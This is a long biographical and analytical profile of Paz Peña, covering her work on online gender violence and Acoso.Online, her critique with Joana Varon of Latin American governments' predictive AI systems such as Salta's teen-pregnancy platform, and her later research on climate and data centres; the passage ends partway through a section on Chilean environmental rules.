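# Paz Peña: career and work on digital rights, gender, artificial intelligence and climate

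## Who is Paz Peña, and what did she do about online gender violence?

Paz Peña Ochoa is a Chilean journalist, researcher and consultant who works on the social and environmental effects of digital technology in Latin America. Her early work was on digital rights, which are human rights such as privacy, free expression and freedom from violence as they apply to the internet and digital technology. She focused mainly on online gender violence, which is abuse that targets people because of their gender and is committed or made worse with digital tools. She later worked on governments' use of artificial intelligence through notmy.ai, a project with Joana Varon of the Brazilian feminist organisation Coding Rights, and then on climate and data centres through the Latin American Institute of Terraforming.

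Peña has a degree in journalism and social communication from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Valparaíso and a master's in gender and culture from the Universidad de Chile, according to her profile at Digitally Connected, a network on young people and digital media. She was advocacy director of Derechos Digitales when the profile was published. The non-profit has defended human rights in digital environments in Latin America since 2005. Her years in that post and the campaigns she ran there are unconfirmed.

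It is also unconfirmed when she became an independent consultant. Her author profile in GISWatch, a series of reports on the information society, is titled *Paz Peña* and describes her as an independent consultant and activist with more than 15 years of experience, but gives no starting year. The first firm dates in this part of her career are from 2017. Acoso.Online, a website for people whose intimate images had been published without permission, opened in June of that year. Peña also coordinated a regional report on online gender violence that came out in November. Acoso.Online won a grant to expand in 2018, and in the mid-2020s Peña advised on a study of how countries should legislate on the problem.

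### The regional report of 2017

The report was intended for Dubravka Šimonović, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on violence against women, an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council. She was preparing a study of online violence, published in 2018. Nine organisations from eight countries wrote a joint submission on the situation in Latin America: Derechos Digitales from Chile, Asociación por los Derechos Civiles from Argentina, Hiperderecho from Peru, InternetLab and Coding Rights from Brazil, TEDIC from Paraguay, Fundación Karisma from Colombia, IPANDETEC from Panama and the Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales from Mexico.

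*Recommendations on technology-related Violence Against Women (VAW) for the UN*, a shorter text by Peña and Varon, brought the regional report's main points to a wider public. It also condensed two other reports: a Brazilian study coordinated by Coding Rights and InternetLab, and an Acoso.Online study of how internet platforms respond to Latin American users. The recommendations draw on all three reports, so not every point comes from the nine organisations.

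Peña and Varon argued that online and offline violence form a continuum. A threat or a leaked photograph has consequences at work, at home and in the street, and officials who treat it as purely an online matter let the abuser off. In most of the Latin American cases they had seen, they wrote, the attackers used their own names, the victim knew them, or investigators could easily have identified them. They argued that officials who blamed anonymity for a stalled case were mostly making an excuse, and that the police and courts lacked the training and the will to investigate. Women who did go to the authorities were often harmed again by the way officials treated them.

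That is a strong claim about a whole region, and the text has no case counts or survey figures to support it. Peña and Varon credited helplines and other community projects with the most comprehensive data on the problem, and they asked states to publish regular national statistics in open formats, which suggests they had little official data to work with. The claim may well be right, but it is best read as the judgement of people who dealt with victims, based on the cases that reached them.

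Peña and Varon wrote that drafting new bills in Latin America was "almost a secondary call". They said states should first enforce the laws they had, train police, prosecutors and judges, and adopt clear protocols for receiving and documenting complaints. They wanted strong data protection law, because many attacks exploit the mass of personal information that companies collect. They also asked states not to criminalise encryption or anonymity in the name of protecting women. Both protect women who speak about sexual and reproductive rights where the authorities punish such speech, and Peña and Varon thought investigators already had enough means of surveillance to find an attacker.

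The recommendations for platforms are more practical. A woman reporting an intimate image might have to choose among several categories (privacy, pornography, even copyright) with no indication of which would work. Peña and Varon proposed a single, clearly visible portal for gender violence, modeled on the portals many platforms already ran for copyright owners. They asked for reporting tools in local languages, final decisions by people who know the region, and an answer to every complaint. They also wanted companies to notify the person who posted the material, give that person a chance to appeal, and publish yearly figures by type of violence and country.

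Šimonović's 2018 report likewise has separate recommendations for states and for internet intermediaries. That division is common in UN documents, so it does not prove that she drew on the Latin American submission.

### What Acoso.Online offered

Much of this advice depended on institutions changing. Acoso.Online was for people who needed help before then because someone had shared intimate images of them without their consent. Its makers called this "non-consensual pornography" in the site's early texts and avoided the popular label "revenge porn". Revista YA's *Cibervenganza* (2019) reported that Chilean legislators also dropped the equivalent Spanish word, because it did not fit the circumstances in which people record such images.

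Peña worked on Acoso.Online. Programa FRIDA, a regional fund for internet projects, describes it on its project page as the first site in Latin America for victims of this abuse. Francisco Vera Hott was one of the site's creators, and its printed material carries the name of the Acoso.Online collective. How the members divided the work is unconfirmed.

The clearest guide to its method is a leaflet, Acoso.Online's *Pornografía No Consentida*, which sets out five kinds of advice. Suppose a former partner has posted a woman's photographs. The site would take her through the following:

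1. **Report the images to the platform.** The website had specific instructions for search engines, social networks, content managers, pornography sites and messaging services. The collective called this one of the fastest ways to act, and warned that the reporting tools were often far from perfect.
2. **Find out which laws apply.** The collective told victims to look beyond criminal law, since civil, labour, constitutional and family law might also protect them.
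3. **Take the case to the justice system.** For each country the site explained who may file a complaint, where and how to do it, and what rights the victim has during the case.
4. **Take control of the technology.** This was advice for the next time: whether to show faces, whether the phone makes an automatic copy in the cloud, who will have access to the file and for how long, and whether a platform really deletes what a user removes.
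5. **Talk about it in the community.** Friends, colleagues or fellow students could hold a discussion, ask why the abuse had happened among them, and agree on how to support the victim.

Only the first three could help someone whose pictures were already circulating. The fourth, advice on safer habits, can sound like blame for earlier ones. Vera addressed this problem in an interview with LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. He said the collective opposed campaigns that tell people not to share intimate images, because the responsibility lies with whoever uses them without consent. He still recommended some precautions, such as hiding faces and tattoos, using encrypted messaging and limiting the file's metadata (hidden information about time, place and device). In a similar spirit, the leaflet is based on the assumption that adults will go on sending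 such pictures, and it calls for everyone in them to consent separately to the recording, storage and publication.

The fifth kind of advice reflects the collective's view of the harm. The leaflet lists anger, guilt, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also the loss of a job, expulsion from school or university, and withdrawal from circles of friends. Removing a photograph does not undo those losses, because they depend on how other people react to it.

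In 2018 Programa FRIDA gave the project a grant to grow. The project planned to work with a group of specialists, La Robota, to build an encrypted chatbot that would guide victims privately in Spanish and Portuguese. It also planned to explore easier ways of reporting images, including hashing, in which software computes a short code from a picture so that a platform can recognise the same picture if someone uploads it again. Peña and Varon strongly discouraged platforms from deleting content automatically, arguing that software misreads the nuances of speech and produces too many false positives, but they said they welcomed technical solutions that respected human rights. Hashing is compatible with their advice as long as a person first decides that an image is abusive and the software only looks for copies.

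It is unconfirmed whether the collective finished the chatbot or the hashing work. It used the FRIDA money to expand the site's coverage to 14 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, with material in Spanish, Portuguese and English. Local experts wrote the legal information for each country. By March 2020, when the collective reprinted its leaflet, there was also advice for Spain.

Neither Programa FRIDA nor LACNIC gives figures for the site's visitors, for people who got images removed, or for complaints that reached a court. The site's reach is therefore known only by country and language, and its effect on victims cannot be measured. It is also unconfirmed whether the site still operates in 2026. Reporting procedures and laws change, so an outdated guide can send a victim to the wrong place.

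### The dispute over criminal law

The usefulness of Acoso.Online's second and third kinds of advice depends on the law behind them. During the same years, legislators in several Latin American countries proposed making the non-consensual sharing of intimate images a specific crime. The argument for a specific offence is that it shows police the conduct is serious, gives prosecutors a definite charge, and can reach people whom older laws may miss. The Chilean bill that Revista YA described covered people who obtained the images and passed them on without having taken part in the recording. Images often spread this way, and a law against secret filming or breaking a confidence may not apply to a stranger who forwards a file.

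Verónica Ferrari and Maia Levy Daniel set out the free-expression objection in detail in *Criminalization of Discriminatory Expression in the Americas* (2017), which they wrote for CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression at the Universidad de Palermo in Buenos Aires. This paper too began as a submission to Šimonović. They judged three bills in the Argentine Congress against the American Convention on Human Rights' test for limits on speech. Any limit must have a clear basis in law, serve a purpose that the Convention recognises, and be necessary and proportionate to that purpose.

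CELE found little to criticise in the bills' aims, since protecting privacy and fighting discrimination are legitimate, but it found their wording unclear. Two of the bills would have punished anyone who distributed, without permission, material showing "nudity or semi-nudity" or any part of the body with its sexual nature emphasised. Such loose wording could cover images far removed from the abuse the legislators had in mind. It would also put at risk the people the bills were supposed to protect, because women and sexual minorities publish much of the material on sexuality, gender and reproductive health that a vague ban on nudity might suppress.

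CELE therefore wanted criminal penalties to be a last resort, and to be precisely worded if a country did adopt them. It preferred codes of conduct for platforms, education in gender and digital security, and an independent public body that could receive complaints but would not monitor or remove content. Careful drafting can meet much of this objection. CELE itself cited Danielle Citron, an American legal scholar who has argued for making the conduct a crime, on the need for exact definitions. Better drafting cannot settle whether prosecution works. CELE noted that evidence on the effect of criminal laws was scarce in Argentina and several other Latin American countries, which weakens confident claims on either side.

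Peña's position overlaps with CELE's but has a different basis. She and Varon wrote that a crime committed by electronic means does not always need a new offence, because an existing one may be enough, or may only need rewording. They asked for education and prevention alongside punishment. They most strongly criticised laws on defamation and other crimes against "honour". They argued that public officials had used such laws to silence critics, and that a law that treats a leaked sexual image as damage to a woman's honour repeats the moral judgement that makes the leak hurtful.

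Peña and Varon still included the duty to investigate, prosecute and punish those responsible among the possible forms of reparation, along with psychological treatment and the re-education of offenders. They also wrote that freedom of expression does not protect racism or discrimination, and urged states to enforce laws against both. CELE, by contrast, was wary of most of the roughly 30 bills on discriminatory acts that had come before the Argentine Congress since 2012. In the LACNIC interview, Vera held a similar view to Peña's. He supported rules to combat and punish the abuse, with an emphasis on repairing the damage and preventing more of it, but opposed disproportionately long prison sentences.

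The disagreement is about why cases fail. Peña and Varon believed that the police already have a usable offence and do not investigate, in which case a new article in the penal code will change little. But training prosecutors will not help if no offence fits the case. Which explanation is right can vary between countries, or between offenders in the same country, which is a good reason for Acoso.Online to have asked local lawyers to write each national guide.

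### Chilean law and Peña's later advice

Legislation can move slowly, as it has in Chile. By February 2019 the image-sharing bill had passed the Chamber of Deputies and gone to the Senate, and two deputies who backed it told Revista YA they hoped it would become law by the end of the year. On 1 December 2020 the Chamber received a wider bill on digital violence, according to Ministerio del Interior de Chile's *Resultados Consulta Ciudadana Virtual sobre Violencia Digital* (2023). Its definition covers any act through technological means that harms a person's integrity, dignity, intimacy, freedom or private life, or that causes psychological, economic or other suffering. This describes the problem thoroughly, but using it to define a crime would invite the complaint that CELE made about the Argentine bills.

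Chile's general law on violence against women, *Ley 21675*, has been in force since 2024. It defines sexual violence as any conduct that violates, disturbs or threatens a woman's sexual and reproductive freedom, integrity or autonomy, which includes publishing her intimate pictures without her consent. The law also recognises "symbolic violence", which covers messages and images, on any platform, meant to make degrading stereotypes or the subordination of women seem natural. However, a victim who wants a prosecution needs an offence in the criminal law, and these definitions alone do not create one. In December 2024, two law students at the Universidad de Valparaíso were still examining how the law should classify the conduct as a crime (Contreras Fernández and Guzmán Letelier, 2024, *Tipificación jurídica de la difusión no consentida de material íntimo*). It is unconfirmed whether Chile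 has a specific offence in late 2026 that covers sharing adults' intimate images.

Recent Chilean figures give some support to Peña's emphasis on enforcement. Salinero (2026), in *II Consulta Ciudadana Virtual sobre Violencia Digital en Chile*, reported the results of an online consultation that UN Women and the Interior Ministry held between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the women who took part, 47% said they had experienced digital violence, against 30% of the men. 61.5% of women did not report it to the authorities, mainly because they distrusted institutions, so the question of which article of the penal code applied did not arise. The 390 participants chose to answer, and four in five were women, so the percentages do not describe Chile as a whole.

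Online abuse restricts free expression. In the consultation, 39.8% of women who were leaders or defenders of rights reported attacks in the previous year, compared with 10.7% of men in similar roles. Some women had responded by toning down their comments or avoiding political subjects. CELE warned that laws against online abuse can also restrict speech, and Peña and Varon's recommendations tried to take account of both problems.

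Peña continued to advise on these questions after her main work had shifted to other subjects. Lara Castro and Meira (2024) thanked her as one of 24 expert advisers in *Combatiendo la violencia de género facilitada por la tecnología*, a discussion paper on legislation against online gender violence that Derechos Digitales published with support from the UN Population Fund. The English text dates from 2024 and the Spanish edition from 2025. Advisers comment on a draft but aren't responsible for its conclusions, so the paper is better evidence of Peña's standing in the field than of her exact opinions.

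Its argument is nonetheless close to the one she and Varon had made. Lara Castro and Meira compared eight laws or bills, from Mexico City, Peru, Canada, Australia, Ethiopia, the Philippines, Nepal and Bulgaria. Five of them deal with the non-consensual sharing of intimate images, including Peru's 2018 decree and Mexico City's 2020 "Olimpia Law", so some Latin American legislators had by then adopted specific rules. Lara Castro and Meira found that countries around the world still relied mainly on criminal justice, that victims met obstacles in court, and that impunity was widespread. In many cases, they wrote, legislation had failed to protect the expression of women and LGBTQIA+ people and had even put them at risk. They called for alternatives to criminal law that addressed reparation and the responsibility of digital companies. The UN Population Fund published guiding principles for legislators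 and policymakers that drew on their research.

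## What did Peña and Joana Varon argue about AI used by governments?

From 2019, Peña and Joana Varon asked what consent means for personal data, especially when a government controls a service that a person needs. They concluded that Latin American governments should not have built some of the systems then used to score poor families, and that clearer consent forms or cleaner data would not have fixed those systems.

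Varon founded and directs Coding Rights. She was also a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy in 2022, according to the author notes in Varon and Peña's *Not My AI* (2022). Peña joined Coding Rights' collaborative council in 2014, three years before she and Varon wrote their recommendations on online violence. Peña also spent eight years as advocacy director of Derechos Digitales, according to the same notes.

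Peña and Varon's joint research on consent began with *Consent to our Data Bodies*, which Coding Rights published on 8 March 2019. Privacy International, a British charity, supported it through a project funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre. Later that year, they wrote an essay for GISWatch criticising an Argentine system designed to predict teenage pregnancy. Global Voices brought the essay to more readers in January 2020 as *Decolonising AI*. The essay grew into notmy.ai, which maps and criticises AI systems used by Latin American public bodies. According to Coding Rights' *Why Is Artificial Intelligence a Feminist Issue?*, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups working on internet rights, supported that project.

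### Consent when refusing has a price

In *Artificial intelligence and consent*, an article for *Internet Policy Review*, Varon and Peña (2021) start from the idea that consent makes some acts permissible that would otherwise be wrong, such as sex or the use of someone's data. Liberal theory usually assumes that the person consenting is free, rational and independent. The feminist writers they draw on object that this leaves out power. The scholar Y. Pérez argued that the important question is whether a person is in a position to consent at all, since a woman's "no" to a harasser often has no effect. The philosopher Geneviève Fraisse distinguished consent that a person embraces from consent they merely endure. Sara Ahmed described subordination as being "deprived of no".

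Varon and Peña conclude that consent counts only if the person could have refused without serious loss and can still withdraw it later, so judging it means looking at money and status as well as the signature. Refusal also has to be partly collective, because people in a weak position may lose too much by refusing. Ahmed argued that those with more security may have a duty to refuse on their behalf or alongside them.

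An "I agree" button does badly on this test because it is all or nothing, hardly anyone reads the terms, and the company that wrote them may not know how it will use the data. AI adds to the problem because software can infer new facts from data people gave for another purpose, and cameras and household sensors collect data without showing anyone a consent screen. Some critics want to fix the consent process with shorter notices, separate choices for separate uses, and data collection that is off by default. Varon and Peña agree with the legal scholar Julie Cohen that privacy depends on the conditions people live in, and that individuals cannot secure it by managing their own data.

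Families that need a state benefit can't go elsewhere if they dislike the terms, as a website's customers sometimes can. In Colombia, people in the survey behind SISBÉN, a scoring system for social benefits, had to let the state share their data with other databases or risk losing support. In Chile, families had to sign a letter of acceptance to receive help from the local childhood offices. The ministry also supplied a sample letter for families who refused, in which they declared that they were refusing "in full knowledge of the potential benefits of this service". Varon and Peña read that wording as pressure to stay in.

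This is the strongest part of their argument, because it holds whether or not the predictions are accurate. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data, as they acknowledge, and a state can often rely on the public interest instead. They reply that a system that automates old inequalities is hardly in the public interest. That reply needs evidence that the system does automate inequality, which a theory of consent cannot provide.

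Peña and Varon propose collective consent as an alternative. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) requires free, prior and informed consent before anyone relocates a people from its land, and they ask why communities should not have a similar say over data and AI. They do not explain who would speak for people claiming a benefit, or what would happen if those people disagreed. Indigenous peoples usually have their own institutions for such decisions, while people on a benefits register may never have met.

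### The map and the seven categories

With notmy.ai, Varon and Peña moved from studying the consent form to studying the systems behind it. They collected cases through desk research and a questionnaire sent to digital rights networks, and the website had an open form for suggestions. By April 2021 they had mapped 24 projects in Chile, Brazil, Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay, covering courts, education, policing, social benefits and public health. Several were pilots or at an early stage.

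They included only projects they judged likely to harm gender equality, and they said the map was not a complete record. APC later announced that the research had found likely harm "in 24 of the projects mapped", which wrongly suggests that the map also included projects without likely harm. The map is good evidence that six governments were trying such tools, but it can't show how often public-sector AI does harm.

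Varon and Peña (2022) set out their position most fully in *Not My A.I.*, which the Carr Center published on 17 October 2022. They argued that work on "ethical" or "fair" AI concentrates on transparency, accountability and data protection, and so misses the wider politics of these systems. Similarly, they called universal human rights important goals but wrote that "Rights are not universally accessed". They argued that applying these rights as if everyone were in the same position overlooks existing power relations.

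That objection is fair to some human-rights work but not all. Varon and Peña relied on two UN experts, Philip Alston and Tendayi Achiume, who had used human-rights arguments to criticise digital welfare and racial discrimination in technology. Varon and Peña wanted feminist theory to be used alongside human rights.

The longer report, *Not My AI*, sets out their "oppressive A.I." framework, which has seven categories:

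- **Surveillance of the poor:** the state turns poverty into machine-readable data and uses it to monitor people and decide what they receive.
- **Embedded racism:** the data or design reproduces racial exclusion while looking objective.
- **Patriarchal by design:** the system sorts people into two genders or reinforces sexist and heterosexual norms.
- **Colonial extractivism of data bodies and territories:** companies and states take personal data, and the minerals and energy that AI needs, while most of the gain goes elsewhere.
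- **Automation of neoliberal policies:** software helps a government to cut welfare spending, narrow the group of recipients or attach stricter conditions.
- **Precarious labour:** the system depends on insecure, badly paid people who label images and clean data.
- **Lack of transparency:** the public cannot examine the software, or the people, values and processes behind it.

The word "colonial" comes from the decolonial critique of technology, which argues that power relations inherited from colonialism still determine who gains from a technology and who is harmed by it. Varon and Peña wanted officials to use the categories before building anything, and to ask who requested the technology, who profits, who loses, and whether it should exist at all. They also had a more hopeful exercise, a card game called the Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies, in which players imagine tools based on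 values such as consent, autonomy and social justice. Coding Rights and the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock had made the game.

### Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta

The case Varon and Peña studied longest was the Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social, a project of Microsoft and the Ministry of Early Childhood in the Argentine province of Salta. They date the pilot to 2015. The platform became notorious in 2018, while the Argentine Congress was debating abortion. Salta's governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that a name and address were enough to predict, five or six years ahead, which girl was "86 percent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy.

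The system held data on 200,000 residents of the city of Salta, including 12,000 girls and women aged 10 to 19, according to Wired's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022). The data covered age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability and whether the home had hot water. Field workers visited the girls' homes, asked questions, took photographs and recorded GPS positions. El Cronista's *Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas* instead described information from the social security agency and the Ministry of Social Development. Both accounts may be true, but there is no official documentation to settle it.

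The developers claimed that the model was right 98.2% of the time. High accuracy can mean little when the predicted event is uncommon. For example, if five girls in a hundred became pregnant, a program that always predicted "no" would be right 95% of the time but would identify none of the five.

The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires examined the method that a Microsoft engineer had posted online and found that statistical errors had inflated the results. It also found the data unsuitable. The survey recorded pregnancies that girls admitted to, at a time when abortion was legal only after rape or when the mother's health was at risk. Luciana Ferrer, a researcher at the laboratory, pointed out that some privileged girls could get a safe abortion, while others would hide a pregnancy from an interviewer. A model trained on the answers would therefore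 predict who reports a pregnancy, which may differ from who becomes pregnant. The answers also covered past and present pregnancies, which are a poor basis for a forecast five years ahead. The database lacked information on sex education and access to contraception.

The promoters presented the platform as prevention. A Microsoft representative said it would identify characteristics that might lead to pregnancy or dropping out of school, and alert the government so it could act. IHU Unisinos (2023) quoted announcements that people would submit their data voluntarily. Ana Pérez Declercq, director of the Observatory of Violence Against Women, told Wired that refusing would be hard because families depended on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk. Her point illustrates the consent paper's argument. It is unconfirmed whether Microsoft or the ministry ever answered the laboratory's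 statistical criticism.

Varon and Peña concluded that the platform "ticks all the boxes" of their framework. Their evidence is strong for some of these, such as the state's collection of detailed data on poor families. By their account, the database used for the predictions held data only on girls and women, ignoring the role of boys and men in pregnancy. It also included children of ten, whose pregnancies could only result from sexual violence. They said less about race, though the fields for ethnicity and country of origin are a reason for concern, and Wired reported that the families included Bolivian migrants and members of Indigenous communities. Their account of the case gives no evidence of precarious labour, which leaves at least one part of their conclusion unsupported.

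Peña and Varon's best original research on transparency examined the platform in Brazil. In September 2019, the Ministry of Citizenship signed a six-month agreement with Microsoft to test a version called Projeto Horus. The agreement released Microsoft from responsibility for losses and damages. Peña and Varon filed information requests to find out what had happened, and in December 2020 the ministry replied that it had no information on the margin of error and was not using the technology. Microsoft cancelled an interview after receiving their questions.

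By then the platform had also spread to other Argentine provinces and to La Guajira in Colombia. In early 2022, Wired could not confirm whether Salta had suspended it, and its status in 2026 is unconfirmed.

### A risk score for Chilean children

Chile's government awarded the pilot of its Sistema Alerta Niñez, or Childhood Alert System, by public tender to two university centres, one at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand and one at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile. The developers studied the records of children whose rights had been violated, looked for family conditions that preceded the violations, and built a model to find children now living in similar conditions. The software could score each child in the ministry's databases about once a month, and local childhood offices would use the scores to decide whom to contact first.

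The government stressed that the score was one of several sources of information and that people made the final decision. Varon and Peña doubted that this was enough, since staff may trust a number over their own judgement, and nobody had studied how they used it. They were also troubled by the developers' remark that they did "not see similar concerns regarding race" in Chile. Children's rights groups had already warned that the system would stigmatise Indigenous, migrant and poor families.

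The government found that it needed an audit for bias. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for one and Eticas, a Spanish consultancy, carried it out, but the government refused to let Varon and Peña see the results. Varon and Peña judged that the system fit most of their categories. It is unconfirmed whether Chile still uses the system in 2026 or whether the audit has since been published.

### Harm, or a risk of harm?

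Varon and Peña mostly wrote about risk, calling harms "likely" and policies "potentially discriminatory", although the word "oppressive" and the ticked boxes suggest a stronger claim. Showing that the Salta platform's predictions harmed girls would require evidence of what happened to those it flagged, such as whether officials treated them differently or whether they got less help than other girls. There are no official data on the platform's accuracy or outcomes. *Incident 188* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still lists the harm as alleged.

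Officials collected intimate data from girls whose families could hardly refuse. If the argument about consent is right, this was already a harm, and no follow-up is needed to establish it. The rest of the case shows a serious risk but not actual harm, in large part because the governments involved were secretive.

There is a reasonable case for predictive tools. Child protection offices have limited staff and must decide which families to visit first. Without a score, that decision depends on who reports a concern and on an official's judgement, which can be just as biased and is harder to audit. Software can check every record and may find a child whom nobody has reported. Alejandra Candia, then Chile's undersecretary of social evaluation, said the system would let the government reach children before their situation became irreversible. The OECD's *AI use cases in LAC governments* also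 described huge potential for AI in governments' internal processes and public services.

Varon and Peña cited a 2020 report by What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research centre, as evidence that prediction works poorly in children's social care. In 2015, researchers in New Zealand proposed to compare a model's predictions with what happened to real children, without showing the scores to any caseworker. The minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study and wrote that "Children are not lab rats". She was apparently worried that the researchers might identify children in danger and do nothing for them. Stopping the study also left the model's accuracy untested.

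Argentina's record on teenage pregnancy also suggests that the prediction may not have been needed. The number of babies born to adolescent mothers fell from 94,079 in 2017 to 46,236 in 2022, according to Primera Edición's *Misiones evalúa la contratación del equipo técnico del Plan ENIA*. *La consulta de Jacinta*, a training text from the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), credits Plan ENIA with the fall. The plan was a national programme of sex education, counselling and free contraception that ran from 2017 to 2023. The figures do not prove that it caused all of the fall, but they show that births could halve during a programme whose main tools were absent from Salta's database.

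A weakness of the framework is that it has categories but no measurements. Varon and Peña set no threshold for calling a system racist or opaque, did not weight the categories, and did not say what evidence would justify leaving a box empty. Two careful readers could fill in the same chart differently. Varon and Peña might reply that they called it a work in progress and a general guide for questions, and that a checklist for use before a launch cannot contain results from after it. That is a good defence of the checklist, but it also means that a full row of ticks is a reason to stop and investigate, not yet a finding of harm.

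### Who took the framework up

Juliana Guerra acknowledged this limit in a guide to feminist AI for Derechos Digitales, Peña's former employer. She presented the framework as a way to analyse the potential harms of automated decisions, and said that indicators of concrete impact were beyond the guide's scope. She also argued that people in technology should change what they consider rigorous or verifiable. That debate may be worthwhile, but a ministry deciding whether to close a programme would still need to know how many families it had wrongly flagged.

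In 2024, T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency, published a policy brief that reproduced the framework's diagram. TecScience, a magazine of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, listed the notmy.ai map among the references for an article on algorithmic government in Latin America. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has applied all seven categories to a new group of systems, or used them in a study or policy in 2025 or 2026.

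Anyone who did so would have to update them, because Varon and Peña studied tools that score people from surveys and administrative records, and the Carr Center paper came out six weeks before ChatGPT. In March 2025, the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia started a broader project on algorithms throughout the public sector of Latin America and the Caribbean, and by July it had published Systems of Public Algorithms' *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (2025). An inventory that does not select projects for their likely harm is a better starting point for finding out how common the problems in Salta and Chile are.

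## Why did Peña turn to climate and data centres, and what does she do now?

Peña founded the Latin American Institute of Terraforming in 2021 to examine how digital technology relates to the climate and ecological crises. She has since written a book on the subject, studied data centres in Chile, Mexico and Uruguay as a Mozilla Fellow, and launched an online repository for communities where companies plan to build them. Data centres, which house the servers that store and process data, need electricity, cooling and backup power.

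Peña's personal reasons for turning to climate and data centres are unconfirmed, but her earlier work had already touched on related issues. In notmy.ai, she and Varon listed minerals and energy among the things companies take from poorer regions. In 2023, at a Coding Rights workshop during the RightsCon conference in Costa Rica, she argued that the technology industry's global production chain shifts environmental damage onto the most marginalised people. In her Mozilla Foundation essay *Artificial Intelligence will Clash with Environmental Justice*, she wrote that people had so far judged AI mainly by its effects on democracy and human rights, and predicted that from 2025 those concerns would increasingly overlap with demands for environmental justice.

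### The Latin American Institute of Terraforming

The Institute applies the word "terraforming", which usually means making another planet habitable, to Earth. In a speaker profile, the OECD calls the Institute an independent space for regional analysis of the social and environmental effects of digital technology, and lists Peña as its coordinator. The size of its staff and budget is unconfirmed. The Institute avoids social media and publishes through a blog and newsletters, including Gato.Earth, in which two friends exchange monthly letters about technology and the environmental crisis.

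In 2023 the Institute and APC consulted APC's member organisations and wrote a joint submission to the Global Digital Compact, a UN process on the governance of digital technology. On 14 June they had three minutes to present their case to governments, companies and civil society groups. They argued that the UN had to count the environmental costs of digital technology as well as its benefits for the Sustainable Development Goals, because those costs could set back the goals on climate, cities, consumption and life on land. The Institute published a response to the first draft of the Compact in April 2024. Whether either text changed the final agreement is unconfirmed.

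In its other main project of 2023, the Institute worked in Paraguay with TEDIC, one of the organisations behind the 2017 report on online violence, and with Kuña Aty, a women's committee in Táva Guaraní. They asked how rural areas already badly affected by the climate crisis could adapt, and what part digital technology should play. The project shows that Peña does not simply want less technology, since a village with a poor connection may need more of it. The project's results for the women of the committee are unconfirmed.

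### *Tecnologías para un planeta en llamas*

In 2023, Paidós published Peña's book, whose title means "Technologies for a burning planet". *Repensar las tecnologías para encontrar un lugar seguro en el mundo* (Cornejo Silva, 2023), a review in a human rights yearbook at the Universidad de Chile, describes the book's three parts.

The first part is about "technocapitalism", which Peña defines as the latest form of capitalist power. Under it, companies build and depend on a world made of data, and treat the universe as a potentially endless source of it. Peña argues that this economy's devices and networks depend on metals, minerals and energy, although people often imagine it as immaterial. She adds that some supposedly green policies only move the environmental damage elsewhere.

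The second part illustrates those material harms with examples such as carbon emissions, devices that soon become obsolete, data centres' water use, round-the-clock cryptocurrency mines, and disputes over land for energy projects. One case is El Estor in Guatemala, where companies mine nickel on Indigenous land. According to Cornejo Silva, sixteen Maya Q'eqchi' communities took Guatemala to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights over the mining permits because the extraction harmed their health, safety and culture. The Institute also blames the mining for polluting Lake Izabal and destroying wildlife.

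El Estor is a good example of what Peña means by displaced costs, because the people who live beside the mine gain little from the products made with its nickel. It shows less clearly how much of the damage is due to digital technology, since nickel also goes into stainless steel and many other goods, and mining there would probably continue if the world bought fewer phones.

In the third part, Peña calls for a just digital transition. She wants to make technocapitalism serve climate goals rather than abolish it, with binding social and environmental rules that take priority over digital growth. Her examples are policies to make equipment last longer and a compulsory certificate of large technology companies' climate footprint, with workers and communities contributing to the assessment. She also says that women often do the work of protecting the local environment, but in the technology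 industry they mostly hold lower-level jobs and have little say in what it builds.

This remedy is milder than the first part might lead a reader to expect. If technocapitalism depends on turning ever more of the world into data, longer-lasting laptops will hardly slow it. Much would depend on whether governments were willing to refuse projects. Cornejo Silva concludes from the book that society must be able to reject technologies whose environmental impact it cannot justify.

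### The Mozilla fellowship and DataCenterBoom!

The fellowship let Peña test these ideas on AI data centres. Mozilla's profile of her describes a study of their social and environmental effects in Chile, Mexico and Uruguay, and a tool to help communities and officials make policy. Mozilla lists her as a 2025 Fellow, but the exact start and end dates are unconfirmed.

In her essay, Peña wrote that she planned to collect data on the effects of AI infrastructure, its demands on land, and the responses of companies and governments, including those that failed. She wrote that she was not offering "recipes or silver bullets". At the Mozilla Festival in 2025, she led a session on what residents can do when a company announces a data centre project. The session description, *An AI data center is set to be built in my town*, lists transparency and the influence of large technology companies on public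 policy among its topics.

The Latin American Institute of Terraforming announced DataCenterBoom!, the information repository for communities, on 12 December 2025. Residents often struggle to get even basic facts about data centres. In *Data centers hide behind NDAs and secrets to settle in Latin America*, Saavedra (2025) investigated the industry's secrecy and described Colón, a town in the drought-stricken Mexican state of Querétaro where a factory worker's taps had run dry. During a drought, people without enough information can suspect a data centre of causing a water problem that it may only be worsening or may not affect at all. A repository can help settle such questions if companies and governments release the figures. The number of communities that have used DataCenterBoom! is unconfirmed.

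### How a rule about diesel affects data centres

In a November 2025 interview with The Guardian, Peña cited Chile as an example of a government attracting data centres by weakening environmental controls. She argued that Chile had assessed data centres because of the diesel they store, and that a change in the threshold then let projects avoid full assessment.

Official documents confirm the first step. Chilean law lists the kinds of project that need an environmental impact assessment, an official review of likely effects before approval. Data centres are not on the list, but large stores of flammable substances are, and data centres keep diesel for their backup generators. Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental (2024), Chile's environmental assessment service, reviewed an expansion of Scala's data centre in Curauma because it would store more than 80,000 kilograms of flammables (roughly 95,000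 litres of diesel). Once a project is under review, officials also examine its water use, noise and emissions.

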